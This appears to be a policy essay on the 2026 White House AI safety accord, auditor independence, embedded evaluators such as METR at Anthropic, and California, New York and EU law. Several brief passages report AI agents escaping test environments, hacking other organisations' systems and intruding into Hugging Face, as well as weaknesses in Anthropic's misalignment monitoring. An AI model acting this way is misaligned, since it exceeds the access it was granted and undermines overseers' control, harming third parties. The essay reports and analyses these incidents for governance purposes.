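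AI developers would find it harder to copy INPO, because misuse usually doesn't damage the developer's own computers the way a nuclear accident can destroy the operator's reactor. Developers abroad can also publish a powerful model without permission, whereas running an American nuclear plant requires a federal licence. DNA synthesis is the closest comparison for misuse, because an attacker needs only one careless supplier. Its record suggests that companies will widely adopt a cheap safeguard voluntarily, but that they will eventually want the law to cover the companies that don't.

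| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Voluntary DNA screening | American DNA policy from October 2027 | AI safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Association members, about a tenth of the companies studied | Every American nuclear utility | Consortium members, with about 80% of capacity | Federally funded buyers and their suppliers | Developers that choose to publish one |
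| Who inspects | Nobody outside the company | INPO, and separately the NRC | Mainly the companies themselves | NIST | Mainly the developers, with some invited outsiders |
| What the penalty is | Expulsion, never used by 2000 | Embarrassment before peers, trouble with insurance, referral to the NRC | Little beyond loss of membership or reputation | Loss of federal funding for up to five years | Mostly lost goodwill |
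| Whether a regulator stands behind it | Not behind the codes | Yes, and it can close a plant | No, only voluntary guidance | Yes, but only through federal funding | Partly, in Europe and some American states |
| Whether losses are shared | Yes, through reputation | Yes, through reputation and payments after a major accident | Only loosely, and a careless supplier may gain customers | Much as under voluntary screening | Partly, through reputation, though rivals may gain customers |

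## The 2026 White House accord, outside auditors and what law adds

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies promised at the White House to let outsiders check their safety controls. The promise is aimed at a real problem, because AI safety frameworks lack outside inspection, which was also one of the main weaknesses of the chemical industry's scheme. But the accord lets the companies decide most details of the inspections.

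### What the six companies signed

The document goes by two names, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI). It is less than 400 words long, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Most of its text appears in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Companies that train and deploy frontier models commit to four layers of control:

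1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and how well they are aligned, "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and ensure that models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
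4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems are fixed.

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. According to the text, turning the four steps into law may eventually make sense. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalty for violations.

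The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed the accord, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text, but neither company signed (Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). The accord therefore covers the developers of the most capable closed models. It doesn't cover the leading Chinese open-weight developers or Amazon, whose Ergo was the highest-scoring American open-weight model in Raschka's December comparison.

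The accord barely addresses misuse. The first commitment lists the relevant dangers, but it commits companies to monitoring their models' abilities, not to blocking people who want to exploit them. None of the four commitments mentions misuse filters, identity checks or account bans. A company that tested its model's hacking skill every week but sold the model to anyone might argue that it had kept the first commitment. The other commitments require companies to fix "issues", but each company decides what counts as one.

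The most specific phrase, about models that hack in unintended ways, concerns the models' own misbehaviour. Mascellino connects it to recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models had reached beyond their test environments. This emphasis makes commercial sense because those incidents embarrassed the companies directly, while a criminal's use of a model may never become known.

The commitments also suit closed models better than open ones. Nvidia and Meta have released models that anyone can download, and neither company can monitor a copy on somebody else's computer. An auditor of such a model could usefully check only what the developer did before the release.

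### What led to it

The Trump administration had already tried voluntary arrangements that year. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order*, reports that the president signed an order on AI oversight on 2 June, less than two weeks after he had postponed a signing ceremony because of doubts about a similar policy. The order let companies give national security agencies early access to the models that were best at hacking. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) stresses that the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch. Ten days later, the government evidently used other means to force Anthropic's newest models offline.

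A voluntary framework followed in August, but it was never made public. A company risks very little damage to its reputation by breaking an unpublished promise, because customers, journalists and rivals cannot tell that it has done so.

Unlike the accord, the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning in September could write one standard for all its members, decide who is qualified to audit them, and expel a company that failed. But it would lack the compulsory membership and federal backing of FINRA, which it is modeled on, and antitrust law might limit the three companies' ability to punish one another or exclude a competitor.

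The accord came together much faster. Semafor and Politico reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was its main architect. According to Stan's account of their reporting, the idea came from a conversation with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and circulated a draft, which Huang and administration officials helped shape. Legislatures rarely produce anything in a week, and speed is one of the standard arguments for self-regulation. The speed may also explain why the text leaves so much undefined.

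Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already taking some of these measures in some form or had promised them before. Outside testing, for example, was among the 2023 pledges. The committee of directors is newer, at least as a commitment shared by several companies. Unlike an internal safety team, directors can dismiss a chief executive.

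### Deadlines for hiring, but not for reporting

The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the signatories met the administration's AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force and once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what the companies agreed to do.

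| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a safety monitoring team of its own |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for its controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have the committee of directors meet and review compliance |

These dates make the accord much easier to check. In January, anyone will be able to ask Meta or SpaceX, which now owns xAI, who its auditor is. The Seoul summit's deadline for safety frameworks also seems to have prompted several companies to publish theirs.

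However, there is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company that hires an auditor in December and receives its first report two years later will have met every deadline. The wording about the board is also weak, as companies "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which carries a Reuters report.

The deadlines are also in a slightly odd order, because each company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards for the auditor to apply. Hiring the auditor first might be useful if the auditor helped the company see what was missing, but an auditor who helps write the standards will find it harder to criticise them later.

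The government is still working out its own position. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and control and accountability of models. The 120 days end in mid-February, about two weeks after the companies' standards are due. The science advisers' findings on misuse may therefore come too late to affect those standards, unless the companies revise them afterwards.

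### Who chooses the auditor, and what the auditor checks

The accord does not define who is qualified to assess an AI company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap, since two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Her firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules on who may perform them, but readers can confirm the gap in the accord's text.

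Under the accord, each company chooses and presumably pays its own auditor. Companies also do this in financial auditing, but there the law sets rules about auditors' independence and a public body inspects the auditors. Without such rules, an auditor may hesitate to upset a valuable customer.

Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years, for a total of $25 million. If reporting a serious flaw creates a 40% chance of losing the contract, reporting it costs the auditor $10 million on average. Keeping quiet costs $5 million on average, because there is a 10% chance that the flaw comes to light and the auditor loses $50 million in other business. An auditor that cared only about money would keep quiet. If a standards body assigned the auditors and the developer could not dismiss them, reporting the flaw would cost the auditor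 nothing. The developer could still pay the fee, since the harm in this example comes from the developer's power to choose its auditor.

Anthropic's trust must approve whoever reviews the company's risk reports, which sets some precedent for moving that choice further from management. The accord does not require anything similar.

A second difficulty is that the company sets the standard for its own audit, because under the third commitment the auditor checks whether controls work "as intended". If a developer designs a filter to stop 60% of requests for help with weapons and the filter stops 60%, an honest auditor should report that it works. That would be accurate, but the public would not learn whether 60% is enough. Nuclear inspectors avoid this problem because they hold every plant to the same expectations.

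The scope of an audit matters as much as the standard. Desai describes an evaluator who agrees to examine only part of a system, then issues a favourable report that customers mistake for a general endorsement. A developer could commission an audit of its biological filters but leave out its safeguards against hacking, which lose it more customers. Desai recommends that auditors disclose their commercial relationships, explain their methods and state what they excluded. She also wants the expectations to be affordable for smaller developers.

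Finally, none of the four commitments includes disclosing the results outside the company. The auditors report to a committee of directors, who owe their duties to the company. Directors who learn of a weak safeguard may well order managers to fix it, particularly if they fear a lawsuit. But an unpublished audit does not help customers choose a careful developer or assure rivals that the company is running its filters. That assurance matters because, in the earlier example of two competing developers, each was willing to be careful only if it thought the other probably would be too.

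### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the signatories have gone further than the accord requires. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR access similar to that of its employees. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

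| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes its own reports | Each assessor publishes independently |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Veto | None | None announced, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |

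Broad access lets evaluators find problems they didn't know to ask about. By reading internal discussions, they may come across a safeguard that staff consider unreliable, which an evaluator with an agreed scope may never learn about. OpenAI's arrangement involves four organisations with different skills, so if one misses something or becomes too friendly with the company, another may notice.

OpenAI's right to ask an assessor to delay a report matters because developers release new models every few months. A report on a weak filter is most useful before the launch. If it appears three months later, attackers have had three months with the model, and the company can reply that it has since replaced the filter. An assessor can refuse the request, but one that wants to be invited back might agree to it.

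Redaction is harder to judge from outside. Companies have good reasons to remove some details, since a full description of how someone got past a biological filter would help others do the same. But a company could also use redaction to hide the evidence behind a conclusion it dislikes. Anthropic limits itself to narrow redactions, but readers of a redacted report have to trust the evaluator to complain if the company goes too far. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and less freedom to publish.

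Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Their access is fairly similar, but bank examiners work for the state, which can require a bank to admit them and order it to change its practices. METR is at Anthropic by invitation and can only report what it finds.

METR's work shows what inside access can add. On 20 October, it published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to be very dangerous. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed.

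METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, and concluded from them that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A careful outsider who relied on the public report would therefore have judged the monitoring too favourably. This is much stronger evidence of the problem than the missing documents in the 2023 scorecard, because Anthropic discloses more than most of its competitors.

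The review covered models that act against their developer's wishes, so it doesn't show how well Anthropic's filters stop people from misusing its models. It does give a reason to be cautious about what any developer publishes on such filters. To Anthropic's credit, the company let METR see the evidence and did not stop it from publishing so critical a judgement. Most companies would rather avoid an embarrassing report like this, and the other four signatories have not announced arrangements as open as these.

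### What the laws require

By late 2026, three laws covered much the same ground as the accord. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers only in August 2026. A code of practice explains how companies can comply with the European law.

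| | White House accord | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Six signatories | Developers of the largest models, with the main duties limited to those with revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers, defined in much the same way | Any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, with stricter duties for the most capable models |
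| Who checks | The company's own team, its auditor and its directors | The state's attorney general, without routine inspections | A new office in the state's financial regulator, and the attorney general | The Commission, which can demand documents and test models |
| What is published | Nothing from the audits | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | A safety framework, and annual reports by the new office | Little, since most reports go to the Commission |
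| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and limits on sales |
| Who can change the rules | The companies and the White House | The legislature, though companies write their own frameworks | The legislature, though companies write their own frameworks | European legislators for the Act, with the Commission overseeing the code |

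SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them choose the safeguards. It also forbids false or misleading statements about whether they have followed the framework. A voluntary promise in the framework therefore becomes a legal duty until the company changes it, which the company can do if it publishes the change and its reasons. The law was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and did not prevent the withdrawal.

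An early dispute showed how hard it can be to enforce rules that companies write for themselves, since ambiguous wording can excuse the company that wrote it. That same month, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it had rated as High risk for hacking. OpenAI's framework seemed to require extra protections against misbehaviour by a model with that rating. OpenAI replied that the protections were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the wording had been ambiguous.

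California's law covers some kinds of misuse better than others. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, if this contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Cyberattacks count only if the model carries them out without meaningful human oversight, so a criminal who directs a model step by step through a break-in may fall outside the definition, however much damage results.

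Its reporting rules are also narrow. Developers must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, but the term mostly covers death, injury and signs of catastrophic risk. Anthropic would probably not have had to report the extortionist who stole data from 17 organisations in 2025. New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, but for ordinary cybercrime the public would still depend on the threat reports that developers choose to publish.

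Neither state requires an outside audit. California came close in 2024, when its legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The governor vetoed it, and under SB 53 companies only have to describe how they use outside assessors. The accord is therefore more demanding than state law on this one point.

The European code goes further than either state. Under it, every developer of a highly capable model must assess weapons and hacking risks. Independent outsiders should take part in the testing, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The results go mostly to the Commission, which has staff to read them and powers to act on them. This is better than sending them only to the company's directors, but the public must trust the Commission to do its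 job.

Meta, whose chief executive drafted the American accord, refused to sign the European code in July 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta must still obey the Act, but it gave up a convenient way of showing compliance. Its choices fit the suspicion that companies prefer rules without penalties, although they could also reflect a real objection to the code's details. Microsoft and Amazon signed the European code but not the accord, perhaps because they saw little benefit in an accord that another company had written.

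### How much a penalty changes the sums

The maximum penalties differ enough to give companies quite different incentives. Suppose a developer with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion could save $100 million a year by leaving out a misuse filter that the law required. The largest European fine would be $1.5 billion, so a company that cared only about money would keep the filter if it thought the chance of that fine was more than about 7%. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which would not deter the company unless prosecutors could prove at least 100 separate violations. A company found in violation would also lose customers and pay legal fees. SB 53 would require the filter only if the company's framework promised it.

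A large maximum fine is of little use if a regulator rarely imposes it, and the European Commission has yet to fine a general-purpose AI developer under the Act. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models.

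Some lawyers argue that the companies' tests fall outside the Act because it exempts research. If they are right, a developer would face fewer duties while testing a dangerous model than after putting it on sale. The planned investigations, like the accord's wording on hacking, are about what the companies' own agents did, but the investigations will also help show how quickly the Commission can act and how much evidence it can obtain, both of which would matter in a case about weak misuse filters.

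American courts may offer another route. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action, based partly on California's computer crime law, over its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face. The plaintiffs say it is no defence that the agents acted autonomously. In a misuse case, the developer would have a better defence, since a person would have deliberately chosen to commit the crime.

The federal government also seems to prefer targeting attackers. At the signing, Trump said he believed that people would use frontier models for good, and that "when they're not, I believe we are going to nab them". According to Duball, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would do this, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues companies that mislead consumers. Punishing attackers is necessary, but it gives developers no reason to spend more on safeguards.

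### The dispute over the accord

The political case for the accord is that there was no alternative in Washington. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI, and Congress has not agreed on any. The Speaker told reporters that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" an earlier congressional report on the subject. A page of promises that includes outside audits is therefore an improvement, and it brings in xAI, which had the weakest safety record of the major American developers.

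Others favour self-regulation for its own sake. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the accord as a path towards a standard that the industry sets for itself. He considers it a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves important questions about frontier AI unanswered. The vice president praised the administration for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that companies need room to innovate partly because safety methods are still improving. This is a fair point about filters, which became far cheaper within a year because researchers were free to redesign them,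 but a weaker argument against audits, since an auditor can check any design.

The French lawyer Eric Barbry raised the main objection in comments to the news agency AFP: "Who will punish companies if they fail to comply with these principles?" He added that an audit will not prevent incidents, but he thought companies could not simply ignore a voluntary code while demands for regulation were growing. The accord may therefore have some force only while legislators are threatening to act.

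Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research institute at Harvard, objects to relying on voluntary measures at all. He argues that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public bears the harm from the companies' decisions. Economists call such harm an externality, and nothing in the accord corrects it. Directors can learn from an audit that their company's safeguards are weak, but the audit does not make the company pay for the harm.

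On 21 September, a week before the White House lunch, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, said that developers of the most advanced models should have to test them and submit to independent review, New Vision reports. The United States, Britain, China and France did not join them. Most leading frontier developers are based in the United States and China, so the declaration would have little effect unless its signatories used access to their markets as leverage, as the EU does.

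The signatories made modest claims for the accord. Zuckerberg and Amodei each called it a start, and Musk said that the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". Peer review could be a strength. American nuclear utilities do much the same through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), though with a powerful regulator behind them. But the accord provides only for regular meetings, not for companies to inspect one another.

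### Why companies ask for regulation

Several of the companies say they want binding rules. In September 2026, weeks before the accord, OpenAI called for mandatory national legislation, according to TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (2026). Anthropic had publicly supported SB 53 a year earlier. Careful companies have a commercial reason to ask for binding rules, since a law would make their less careful rivals pay for safeguards too. DNA makers that already screen their orders have the same reason to want a law.

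A company might also reasonably prefer a statute because it is more predictable. The American government took Fable 5 off the market in June without any AI law, whereas a statute could set in advance how good a filter has to be. A single national law could also replace differing state rules. That would save OpenAI trouble, but whether the public gained would depend on how strict the national rules were compared with the state rules they replaced.

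Critics suspect that developers want rules designed to suit themselves. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy" based on fear, which would burden start-ups and protect established companies. The main evidence against this charge is that SB 53, the law Anthropic supported, exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less from its most demanding duties, so it would affect few start-ups. Sacks, now a venture capital investor, has praised the accord as "the Bretton Woods of Super Intelligence", after the 1944 conference on the world's financial system.

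The critics have a stronger case against OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed in 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models, but told senators two years later that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". The company opposed SB 1047, a California bill that included compulsory audits. Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, was a major donor to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. He gave the money personally, and people can sincerely want one national law while opposing a state's version. But a company that calls for regulation in general, then resists particular bills that include inspections or penalties, may mainly want the goodwill it gets from asking.

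Anthropic's position on SB 1047 was more mixed. It objected to letting the state punish a developer before any harm had occurred. After the legislature weakened the bill, Anthropic wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The company accepted legally required annual audits two years before it signed the accord, but it also helped remove part of what would have made them enforceable.
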